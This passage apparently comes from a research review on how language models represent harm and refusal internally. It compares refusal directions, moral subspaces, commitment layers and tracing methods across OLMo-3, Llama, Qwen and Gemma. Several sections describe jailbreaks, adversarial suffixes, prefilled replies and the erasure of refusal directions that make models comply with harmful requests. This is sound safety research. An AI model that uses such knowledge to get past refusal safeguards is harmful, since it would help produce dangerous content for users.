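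The method uses request twins, which are matched pairs such as a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help managing them honestly. It is a restricted form of activation patching, which the paper calls interchange. It replaces only the part of a state that lies in the first $k$ moral directions with the corresponding part of the twin's state, rather than replacing the whole state.

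Two readings at the decision token, a template token just before the answer, show the effect. The refusal reading is the state's projection onto the refusal direction. The judgement reading is its projection onto a direction that separates states preceding moral approval from states preceding disapproval. For each reading,

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change when only the first } k \text{ directions are swapped}}{\text{change when the whole state is swapped}}$$

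An $R(k)$ of 0.5 means that those $k$ directions reproduce half the effect of a full swap.

| Moral directions swapped | Judgement | Refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Moral judgement draws on more of the subspace as it widens, while the effect on refusal stops growing after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction, taken from the last instruction token as in Zhao and colleagues' work, moved refusal by 0.33 of the full effect, about as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. Random directions barely moved it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 draws on harm and does not use most of the model's moral information.

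The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Sixteen moral directions reproduce only a quarter of the refusal effect, so most of what drives the refusal reading lies outside them. But the harm direction alone reproduces only a third of the effect, and none of the ten attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction simply copied the harm signal.

The study was also small, with only 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In the replication alone, refusal levelled off at about 0.2, but the interval touched zero. The judgement figures came from pairs that all the runs shared, so the replication retested only the refusal curve. Compared directly, judgement and refusal differed by 0.21 in how much they draw on the moral subspace, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take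 about 140 pairs.

The refusal reading also does not reliably match actual refusals. In a test that raised the severity of requests step by step, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful ones, so this test measures movement along an internal direction and not changes in behaviour. On a different set of 100 harmful requests, erasing the refusal direction at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 78 per cent. The model switched from helping to refusing on 33 requests and from refusing to helping on 17. Erasing the judgement direction raised refusals to 74 per cent, while erasing random directions changed nothing, so judgement and refusal may not be wholly independent even in OLMo-3.

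In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgement effect, and the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Refusal in this model apparently draws on moral content broadly. Erasing its refusal direction also cut its accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while erasing random directions did not. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 because refusal in Llama appeared to be settled by layer 16, but acknowledges that the exact choice was discretionary. At the same layer, the OLMo-3 figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the main sweep.

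Qwen2.5-7B fell between the other two models. Its refusal drew on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it drew on moral content as broadly as judgement did. Because the other two models fell on opposite sides, the finding that refusal draws on harm applies to OLMo-3 and not to chat models in general.

### The narrow channel before the answer

Much of the case for separate signals rests on low cosines between directions, and at the decision token these are easy to misread. The states there vary along very few dimensions. In a companion note, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio:

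$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the states along one of their principal axes, and the ratio counts the effective dimensions. It is 10 if ten axes share the variance equally and the others have none, and close to 1 if a single axis has nearly all of it.

At the decision token, the count was 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. OLMo-3's vectors have 4,096 numbers each. At the last token of ordinary content, the counts for the first three models ranged from 42 to 97. A low count makes some sense at a template token because the token is the same in every prompt, so its vector varies only with what attention brings in.

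The narrowness changes what counts as a low cosine. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 equally used dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.01, so 0.3 would be far above chance. With about 15 effective dimensions, random directions often reach 0.3. In OLMo-3, the 95th percentile was 0.41 for a random baseline with the same pattern of variance as the real states.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement directions | 95th percentile of random baseline |
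|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three cosines fall below the baseline, so the study detected no overlap between refusal and judgement. Reblitz-Richardson describes the directions in OLMo-3 and Llama as actively separated, which seems too strong. If directions were spread evenly over 15 dimensions, more than a quarter of random pairs would have a cosine of 0.10 or less. We should therefore expect a low value from two unrelated directions, even without a mechanism that keeps them apart. A low cosine also doesn't rule out a causal link, since Llama has the lowest value in the table and the strongest causal link between moral content and refusal.

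Measuring how much of a direction lies inside a subspace has the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with moral directions held out from the moral subspace, which should overlap with it heavily. At OLMo-3's decision token, their overlap was 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 for random directions. Since the test fails to identify known moral directions, a low overlap for refusal would not show that refusal has no moral content.

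The cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2 needs similarly careful interpretation, particularly because it compares directions from two different token positions. The reply-inversion test is much better evidence because it shows that the two directions have different effects.

### Splitting the refusal direction

The refusal signal can itself be split. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of prompt that Gemma-2-9B declines: requests for harmful content and questions about the model's hidden instructions, which they call self-reference. For each kind, they found a direction that separated it from neutral factual questions at the last prompt token of a middle layer.

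The harmful-content and self-reference directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. The usual refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and neutral prompts, had a cosine of 0.68 with the harmful-content direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where the prompts could be separated perfectly however they were labelled. They treat the directions as candidates and rely on interventions to test them.

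Some experiments used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of more specific features. Disabling the features most associated with harmful content lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of self-reference prompts at 100 per cent. Disabling the self-reference features lowered refusals of self-reference prompts to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful prompts at 95 per cent. However, with the self-reference features disabled, the model mostly replaced formal refusals with vaguer deflections and disclosed little more than before.

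Activating the features on harmless questions had a modest effect. The harmful-content features produced 8 refusals in 50 trials and the self-reference features produced 7 in 50, while random features produced none in 150. The wording of the refusals depended on which features were active. With the harmful-content features, Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish because this was "complex and potentially dangerous". With the self-reference features, it replied that a language model can't personally learn anything.

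The main experiment kept refusal roughly constant and changed only its style. Khindkar and Povarova took self-reference prompts that Gemma already declined and added the usual refusal direction. The model still declined most of them, but now said that the information could harm others. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens, while with random directions it was about 1 to 2. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts had a much weaker effect. The first result also appeared, more weakly, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

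So the usual refusal direction seems to carry some information about why the model is refusing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it encodes only the decision to refuse. But the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase reflects a shift to formulaic refusals rather than to talk of harm. The experiment also used only ten prompts per condition.

Zhao and colleagues had reported that refusal directions are fairly consistent across risk categories while harmfulness directions vary more, which looks contradictory. But their categories covered only harmful requests. Models refuse questions about their hidden instructions for a different reason, so the refusal direction may well be stable across harmful requests without covering every other kind of request that models refuse.

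### How separate the signals are

Other studies also find a division between harm and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network. When the model refused, the accompanying change in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Harm was detectable in the middle layers, while the change accompanying refusal kept growing into the late layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examines attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It found only weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions and directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones.

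The measured similarity between the harmfulness and refusal signals depends heavily on how researchers define them. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness at the instruction token and refusal further downstream. When both directions were taken at the instruction token, from largely overlapping sets of examples, the cosine was 0.98. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. Similarity also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closest around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers.

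The choice of examples may have the largest effect on the measured refusal direction. The usual direction comes from comparing refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also compares refused harmless requests with accepted harmless ones, so refusal varies while every request stays harmless. If refusal were one signal, the two comparisons should give similar directions, but their average cosine was about 0.10. Noise is an unlikely cause, because directions fitted to small random samples of the usual comparison had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction fitted to the full set.

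That result is hard to reconcile with the clustering at the last prompt token. If refused harmless requests lie close to refused harmful ones there, subtracting the accepted harmless requests from either group should give much the same direction. The studies used different models and prompts, and the study behind this result measured one token before the end of the prompt, so both results may be right about what they measured, but at least one of them doesn't generalise.

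There is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal signals can vary separately. In several models, the internal representation of a harmful request at the end of the instruction still resembles those of other harmful requests even when the model answers it. Steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions also has different effects on the model's answer to a question about harm. Counting exactly two signals is mostly a convenience, since harmfulness directions vary with the kind of risk, refusal directions vary with the reason for refusing, and moral judgement overlaps with both to a degree that differs between models. The signals are not independent either, because adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request usually makes a model refuse it. Harm information can therefore drive refusal, and a model that recognises harm but still complies has lost that influence somewhere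 between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer.

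## What counts as the layer where recognition and behaviour part

Researchers use different measures to find the depth at which the harm signal loses its influence. They may track the angle between two directions, the distance between refused and answered requests, the words the model rates most likely, or the effect of an intervention. These measures can give different layers for the same model.

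### Four definitions

The geometric definition uses the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. A researcher computes both at every layer, scales them to length 1 and takes their cosine:

$$\cos\theta_\ell = v_{\text{harm}}^{(\ell)} \cdot v_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}$$

The orthogonality layer is the depth at which this cosine falls below a small value, such as 0.1. From there on, moving a state along the harmfulness direction barely moves it along the refusal direction at the same layer. Later layers may still convert the harmfulness signal into a refusal signal, so orthogonality does not by itself show that the harmfulness signal has lost its influence.

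A definition based on outcomes splits the harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered. Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth thesis, divides the squared distance between the two group means by the scatter within the groups:

$$\text{SNR}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}} \rVert^2}{s_{\text{refused}} + s_{\text{answered}}}$$

The separation layer is the earliest layer where this ratio is clearly higher than it would be with shuffled labels. The AUC of a probe trained to tell refused from answered requests would also work in place of the ratio.

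Refusal evidence gives another definition, for which Weng and colleagues supply the formula. Let $z_w(x)$ be the score that the logit lens assigns to word $w$ when it reads the state $x$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ be lists of refusal words and compliance words. Then

$$E(x) = \log \sum_{w \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_w(x)} - \log \sum_{w \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_w(x)}$$

This is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. At $E = 8$, refusal words are together about 3,000 times as probable as compliance words, and at $E = -4$, compliance words are about 55 times as probable as refusal words. The gap between the two groups at layer $\ell$ is

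$$G(\ell) = \bar{E}_{\text{refused}}(\ell) - \bar{E}_{\text{answered}}(\ell)$$

and the evidence layer is the first where $G$ passes a chosen value. The logit lens reads early layers poorly, because the final matrix was fitted to last-layer states. A gap near zero in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the groups are still alike.

The commitment layer requires an intervention. Let $P(\ell)$ be the share of answered harmful requests that the model refuses once a researcher adds the harmfulness direction at layer $\ell$. With a small cut-off $\varepsilon$,

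$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : P(k) < \varepsilon \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

Strengthening the harm signal at $\ell^{*}$ or any later layer is too late to produce a refusal. The cut-off has to allow for the refusals that random directions of the same size produce, since any large disturbance can change an answer. Of the four definitions, only this one tests what the harm signal causes.

### An invented example

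The figures below are invented. They describe a model with six layers and show how far the definitions can disagree.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC, harmful against harmless | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Cosine of harmfulness and refusal directions | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probe AUC, refused against answered | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
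| Refusal evidence, refused runs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Refusal evidence, answered runs | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | −4 |
| Answered runs that steering turns into refusals | 90% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 5% | 0% |

With cut-offs of 0.75 for the refused-against-answered AUC, 1 for the gap in refusal evidence, 10 per cent for steering and 0.1 for the cosine, the separation layer is layer 3. The gap in refusal evidence is 0, 0, 0.1, 1.4, 6 and 12 at successive layers, and it first exceeds 1 at layer 4, the evidence layer. Steering drops below 10 per cent at layer 5, the commitment layer, and the cosine drops below 0.1 only at layer 6.

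Both layers also depend on the cut-offs chosen. Requiring steering to work in half the runs would move the commitment layer to layer 4. Defining the evidence layer as the point where answered runs start to favour compliance words would move it to layer 5.

Someone who chose the layer by the cosine and tried to restore refusal by strengthening the harm signal would intervene at layer 6, where this never works. The same intervention at layer 3 would restore refusal in 70 per cent of runs, although the words favoured in refused and answered runs hardly differ there.

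The top row shows none of this, because harm is about as readable at layer 6 as at layer 3. A researcher who had only that row would conclude that nothing had happened between those layers.

### Which requests to compare

The top row compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so it can locate where the model recognises harm but not where that recognition stops determining its answer. Locating the second point requires comparing two groups of harmful requests that differ only in whether the model complies.

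Averaging over all harmful requests can hide the failures completely. Suppose the invented model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, and refusal evidence for harmless requests ends at −4. The average for harmful requests at layer 6 is then

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 5.6$$

which is 9.6 above the harmless average. That looks like a model that reliably turns harm into refusal. Yet for the fifth of harmful requests that it answers, the difference from harmless requests is zero.

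Weng and colleagues measure refusal writing by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so their results are more informative about how refusal forms on average than about how it fails.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) reports an experiment in which features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts were a poor guide to which harmful prompts the model would refuse. The model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 37 per cent of the harmful prompts in the evaluation set. The researchersselected 75 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 10 that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or the reverse, and fitted a linear model to predict refusal from them. On a set of harmful prompts that Llama refused half the time, the predictions were right in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Habibi and colleagues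 describe their predictor as low in capacity, and a more flexible one might do better.

Refused requests may be blunter or more severe than answered ones, or about different subjects, and a probe used to compare them could pick up any of these differences. Comparing lightly reworded versions of one request, some refused and some answered, is a fairer test. Running one prompt twice to get both outcomes does not help, because the internal states are identical in both runs until the answer begins, and only the random choice of word differs.

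The answered group should also contain only requests that the model recognised as harmful. Otherwise the groups may separate early because the model missed the harm in the answered requests. Requests that are recognised as harmful but still answered are not hard to find. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts received harmful answers even though a probe at layer 20 had scored them as dangerous.

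### The angle between the directions

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine that *HARC* measured peaks near layer 12 and falls across layers 20 to 28. By the geometric definition, the two signals therefore diverge in the last third of the network.

The same measurement on Qwen2.5-7B shows no layer at which the directions diverge, because they are nearly orthogonal almost throughout. Their cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with a slight rise in layers 13 to 19 and a sharper one at layer 28.

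*HARC* therefore uses a score based on more than the cosine to choose layers for its training method. The score is high where harmfulness and refusal differ in both the prompt and the response, and where each concept keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to response. It selects layers 21 to 24 in Qwen and a band around layer 27 in Llama.

*HARC* computes both directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a chat dataset. The cosine between them therefore describes the average geometry of requests that these models mostly handle correctly, and neither profile involves a request that the model wrongly answered. The cosine shows where one signal could change without the other, which is a precondition for the failure.

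### The most separable layer and the layer with most control

Habibi and colleagues tested the layers of Llama-3.2-3B in two ways to choose a single one on which to train their sparse autoencoder. First, they computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups. They then added the direction to see whether the model refused harmless prompts, and erased it to see whether the model stopped refusing harmful ones.

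| Layer | Separation of harmful from harmless (Cohen's $d$) | Harmless prompts refused when the direction is added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 81% |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0% |
| 9 | 2.42 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.39 | 94% |
| 11 | 2.27 | 38% |

Layer 7 separated the prompts best, but erasing its direction left more than half of the refusals in place. Erasing the direction at layer 10 ended the refusals, and adding it induced them almost every time. These interventions also disturbed the rest of the output less than those at layers 7 to 9. Habibi and colleagues conclude that layer 10 determines whether the model refuses and that the separation at layer 7 reflects something correlated with harm.

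The results support the general point, that separation does not predict control, better than they support the choice of layer 10. Separation hardly varied across these five layers, while the effect of adding the direction ranged from none to nearly total. But each test used 16 prompts, and the results for layers 9 and 10 differed by only one prompt. Adding the direction also had no effect at layer 8, although it worked well at the tested layers on either side, which suggests that the results depend on details such as the strength of the steering. Finally, the prompts were either harmful or harmless, with no separate group of requests that the model wrongly answered. The tests therefore show that this direction has the most control over refusal at layer 10, but refusal may fail at a different layer.

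### Signals that rise and signals that fall

Several studies plot a harm signal across layers and look for a drop. A signal that rises and then falls sharply before the output would fit the idea that late layers override recognition.

In a post on LessWrong, Hoffend (2025) reported such a collapse in Llama-3.1-70B. The study used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to carry harmful intent, and a harmless paraphrase of the base. With $d_\ell$ as the cosine distance between two prompts' states at layer $\ell$, the signal is

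$$D(\ell) = d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

Subtracting the paraphrase removes the effect of changing the wording. For plain harmful requests, the signal grew through nearly all 80 layers, peaked at layers 75 to 77, and fell by 6 to 13 per cent by the end. For 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51 per cent.

One reading of the peak and decline is that the model detects the jailbreak and late layers then override the detection. Hoffend offers three alternatives. Jailbreaks contain role-play framings and fake system messages, and the model may process these unusual structures differently whatever the request. The model may switch from treating the input as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow. Or jailbreak text may be less predictable, in which case the peak and decline would track the model's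 uncertainty. Harmless requests in jailbreak formatting would help distinguish these explanations, but the study included none.

The published example makes the first alternative look likely. Its base prompt already asks how to break into a car, and the variant puts a fake system message in front of the same question. The distance between the two therefore measures the effect of that message more than the effect of harm. The study also compared jailbreaks with plain requests, not successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so it doesn't establish that the decline is linked to compliance.

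Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found no such decline in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. They fitted a separate harm direction at each layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and projected each prompt's last-token state onto it. The projection $p_\ell$ rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B it stayed near zero until about layer 8 and ended above 0.4, while harmless prompts showed no consistent rise.

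They define an onset layer as the first where the projection passes a fixed threshold:

$$\hat{\ell} = \min\{\ell : p_\ell > \tau_{90}\}$$

Recognition began at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for prompts about social stereotypes, so its depth varies with the kind of harm.

The two results can both be true because they use different measures. Hoffend measured the whole distance between two states, which includes formatting. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured along a single direction, refitted at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. A signal can shrink by the first measure while growing by the second. Mohammad and Bayazıt's study also locates only recognition, since it compares harmful with harmless prompts.

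### Refused and answered requests compared directly

Xu compares harmful prompts that a model refused with ones it complied with, as the question requires. The thesis added an adversarial suffix to each of 800 harmful prompts and ran them through Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 752 and gave harmful help on 47. Xu then averaged the model's states over the first eight tokens of each response and computed the signal-to-noise ratio at every layer, with ordinary answers to harmless prompts as a control group.

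| Comparison | Ratio at layer 9, its peak |
|---|---|
| Harmful refused against harmful answered | 0.275 |
| Harmful answered against harmless answered | 0.253 |
| Harmful refused against harmless answered | 0.568 |

All three comparisons peaked at layer 9 of the model's 16. The model's states during harmful answers differed from its states during ordinary answers about as much as they differed from its states during refusals.

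A detector based on distances to known examples ranked harmful answers above refusals with an AUC of 0.960. It was less useful for flagging answers, because only 14 of the 240 test responses to harmful requests were answers and its average precision was 0.587. Catching most of those answers would also mean flagging many refusals.

The main difficulty is that the measurement is taken after the model has written eight tokens. By then, a refusal contains words such as "I can't" and a harmful answer does not, so the states would differ even if they had not differed beforehand. Layer 9 is therefore where a refusal in progress is easiest to distinguish from an answer in progress, and the two may have diverged earlier. Xu also tried the comparison on the prompt alone, but dropped it because differences in prompt format could have been mistaken for differences in the model's response.

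Xu's intervention gives some causal evidence. Steering at layer 9 from the answered average towards the refused average stopped 11 of 14 harmful answers, turning nine into refusals and two into ambiguous responses, and left all 50 harmless answers intact. Most of these failures were therefore still reversible at layer 9, but steering at one layer can't show where they stop being reversible.

### When the definitions disagree in real models

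The layers can come in a different order from the invented example, where refusal evidence splits first. Sarvam-30B, the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, has 19 layers numbered from 0. Its two directions are nearly orthogonal throughout, so there is again no orthogonality layer. Refusing and complying runs separate most along the harm direction at layer 9. Steering along that direction loses most of its effect past layers 11 to 12, and the components that write the refusal act at layers 14 to 18. Commitment therefore comes before most of the refusal writing.

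A sharp increase in refusal evidence therefore does not show that the outcome is still undecided, because late layers may be converting into words an outcome that earlier layers have already determined.

Commitment can also be one-sided. Reblitz-Richardson swapped content between harmful and harmless versions of a request at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding harmful content raised the refusal reading by 0.142, with an interval well above zero, but removing it had no clear effect (a change of −0.014, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.052). Removing it did have a consistent effect at layers below 15.

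Reblitz-Richardson describes Llama as committing early for this reason. By the definition above, Llama had not committed at layer 16, because a stronger harm signal could still bring about a refusal. A model may lose the ability to drop a refusal at an earlier layer than the ability to start one, so a report of a commitment layer should state which of these was measured.

Measuring past the commitment layer can also misleadingly suggest that two models work in fundamentally different ways. At the layers where Reblitz-Richardson first measured refusal, Llama responded much more to added harm than to removed harm, and OLMo-3 did not. When both measurements came from layer 12, Llama's asymmetry changed sign and was no longer clearly different from zero.

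Reasoning models complicate the idea further because the decision can change while the model writes. When GPT-OSS-20B was given the start of an analysis that treated the request as suspicious, it refused all seven harmless requests tested, which it would otherwise have answered. This means the outcome had not been fixed at any layer when the model processed the prompt.

### The layer depends on the token

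The definitions so far specify a layer but assume the token position. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied both. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and patched states from the harmful run into the harmless one, three layers at a time.

Patching at the harmful word produced refusals from the early layers on, as in Arditi and Obeso's experiments. Patching at the next token did almost nothing in early layers and had its greatest effect in intermediate ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the final token. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching only the token after the harmful word made the model refuse more than 60 per cent of harmless requests, compared with about 30 per cent when patching the final token.

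Across 40 prompt pairs, the effective layers were also deeper at tokens further from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues call this path through tokens and layers a refusal trajectory. A researcher looking for the layer where refusal forms will find an earlier layer just after the harmful word than at the end of the prompt.

The name may overstate what the patching shows. The patched state could carry a partly formed refusal, or the information that the request concerns a bomb, which later layers use to refuse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches show only that these states are sufficient for refusal. Each pair also consists of a harmful prompt and a harmless one, so the trajectory describes how refusal proceeds when it works.

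Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, an adversarial suffix at the end of a request cannot alter the harm signal at the tokens before it. Any failure the suffix causes must therefore occur at the suffix tokens or later ones.

A detector that Hu and colleagues trained on the middle layers at all token positions flagged 88 per cent of suffix prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and 85 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed direction read only at the last token flagged fewer than 1 per cent in either model. In Llama, however, that direction caught only 13 per cent of plain harmful prompts, which makes the contrast less striking. Without any defence, the attack failed on 71 per cent of the suffix prompts in Qwen and 88 per cent in Llama, so the detection rates mostly concern requests that the models did not answer.

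The position within the answer also matters. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the reply, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking attention to those words early in the response led to refusal in 24 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for blocking it late. Both blocks covered every layer, so the difference came from timing. A model can therefore become committed to complying at some point in the text as well as at some layer, and a commitment layer measured by steering applies only to the positions where the researcher steered.

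## Tracing methods and what each can show

Researchers commonly use seven methods, including steering, to trace refusal through a model's layers. The methods measure different things, and some require far more resources than others.

| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which words an intermediate state favours | One run per prompt, for all layers |
| Direct logit attribution | How much each component's own output favours refusal words | One run per prompt, for all components |
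| Gradient attribution | An estimate of what patching each component would do | Two forward runs and one backward pass per pair, for all components |
| Steering by layer | Whether a direction can change the answer at a given layer | One generated answer per prompt, layer and strength |
| Activation patching | Whether an internal state is sufficient or necessary for an outcome | One run per pair, location and direction, plus the runs that supply the states |
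| Knockout | Whether the outcome depends on a component | One run per prompt and component |
| Path cutting | Whether an early component acts through chosen later ones | Three runs per pair and direction |

Frank estimates that patching in both directions takes four runs per attention head and prompt pair. Testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 120 pairs would therefore take about 550,000 runs. Researchers usually choose a few candidates with a method that takes less compute and patch only those, so they never test components that the first method missed.

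### Reading an unaltered run

The logit lens gives the refusal evidence $E(x)$ in a state $x$. Weng and colleagues apply it just before and just after a component adds its update $u$, and take the difference as the component's refusal writing:

$$W = E(x + u) - E(x)$$

The score depends on the chosen lists of refusal and compliance words. A component that strongly promotes many kinds of words could score highly without any link to refusal. To check for this, Weng and colleagues also measure how strongly each component promotes 16 matched control vocabularies. A component with no preference for refusal words should have a ratio near 1. Even a score that is specific to refusal describes only the state at that layer, and later layers may cancel the effect.

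Direct logit attribution uses the additive structure of the residual stream to divide the final scores among the components. Frank takes $d$ as the average output vector of several refusal words minus the output vector of the word that would begin the ordinary answer, and computes

$$A_c = \langle \Lambda(u_c),\, d \rangle$$

for each component $c$. Here $\Lambda$ is the model's final normalisation, with its scale fixed at the value it has for the whole state. Subtracting the harmless prompt's $A_c$ from the harmful prompt's shows how much more the component favours refusal when the request is harmful.

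This method misses components that affect the output through other components. An early head that activates ten later heads may have almost no direct effect on the output, and so rank near the bottom. The top of the ranking is also sensitive to the choice of answer word. When Frank replaced the prompt-specific answer word with "The", the old and new scores across all heads had a correlation of 0.98 or more, but the old and new top fives shared only two heads.

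Gradient attribution, also called attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing a component's state $h_c$ with a state $h_c'$ from another run:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_c' - h_c)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_c}$$

where $M$ is the output measure. With $h_c'$ set to zero, this becomes minus the gradient times the activation, an estimate of what removing the component would do.

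The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the state. If a head already places nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though a full swap might redirect its attention entirely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) therefore uses gradient attribution only as a screen. It first patches whole layers, then uses gradients to pick the most influential attention heads in the top five layers, and finally patches those heads and the MLPs exactly.

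### Steering and its random controls

The typical error with steering is to mistake disruption for control, which is why researchers also add random directions of the same length.

Testing the effect of a direction requires comparing it with more than one random direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether adding a harm direction could restore refusal despite the opening words that its jailbreak supplies. Adding it restored refusal for 48 per cent of 100 harmful prompts. The average across 24 random directions was 14 per cent, but individual results ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the harm direction look either very effective or useless.

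The steering strength is another arbitrary choice. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reduces this problem by using an aligned model as the reference when repairing an unsafe version of it. With $v$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired state is

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h_{\text{aligned}}^\top v - h^\top v)\,v$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the state's component along the refusal direction equals that of the aligned model, and the rest of the state is unchanged.

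### Patching in both directions

A patch can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on which run receives it. Let $M(c, r)$ be the output measure when prompt $c$ supplies the component's state and prompt $r$ supplies the rest of the run. With $+$ for the harmful prompt and $-$ for the harmless one,

$$S = M(+,-) - M(-,-), \qquad N = M(+,+) - M(-,+)$$

$S$ shows whether the component's harmful-run state is sufficient to produce refusal in a harmless run. $N$ shows whether refusal in a harmful run needs that state. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress, the two scores can differ completely. Suppose that two heads control refusal and that $M$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer:

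| Refusal requires | $S$ for one head | $N$ for one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads | 0 | 1 |

Arditi and Obeso found six heads in Llama-2 that could cause a refusal, but removing them did not stop the model from refusing. These heads fit the top row. A researcher who tested only whether the heads were necessary for refusal would have discarded them.

The difference $N - S$ measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

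$$|N - S| \le \lVert \delta_c \rVert \, \lVert \delta_r \rVert \, \kappa$$

where $\delta_c$ and $\delta_r$ are the changes that switching prompts makes to the component and to the signals that bypass it, and $\kappa$ is the maximum curvature of the later computation between those states. Similar prompts make both changes small, so the two directions should then agree. In a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word, the rankings of attention heads by $S$ and by $N$ had a correlation of 0.996. In a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is a good reason to patch between matched pairs, apart from their value in training probes.

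The effect of a patch can also depend on how many positions are patched. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-option questions with an instruction either to answer or to withhold the answer. Patching one position from an answering run into a refusing run produced the correct answer every time. The reverse patch at that position never produced a refusal, but patching three positions did so 84 per cent of the time. When the instruction was to give the wrong option, a single-position patch worked in both directions, so the asymmetry seems specific to refusal in this setting. The paper also reports a similar asymmetry with harmful prompts.

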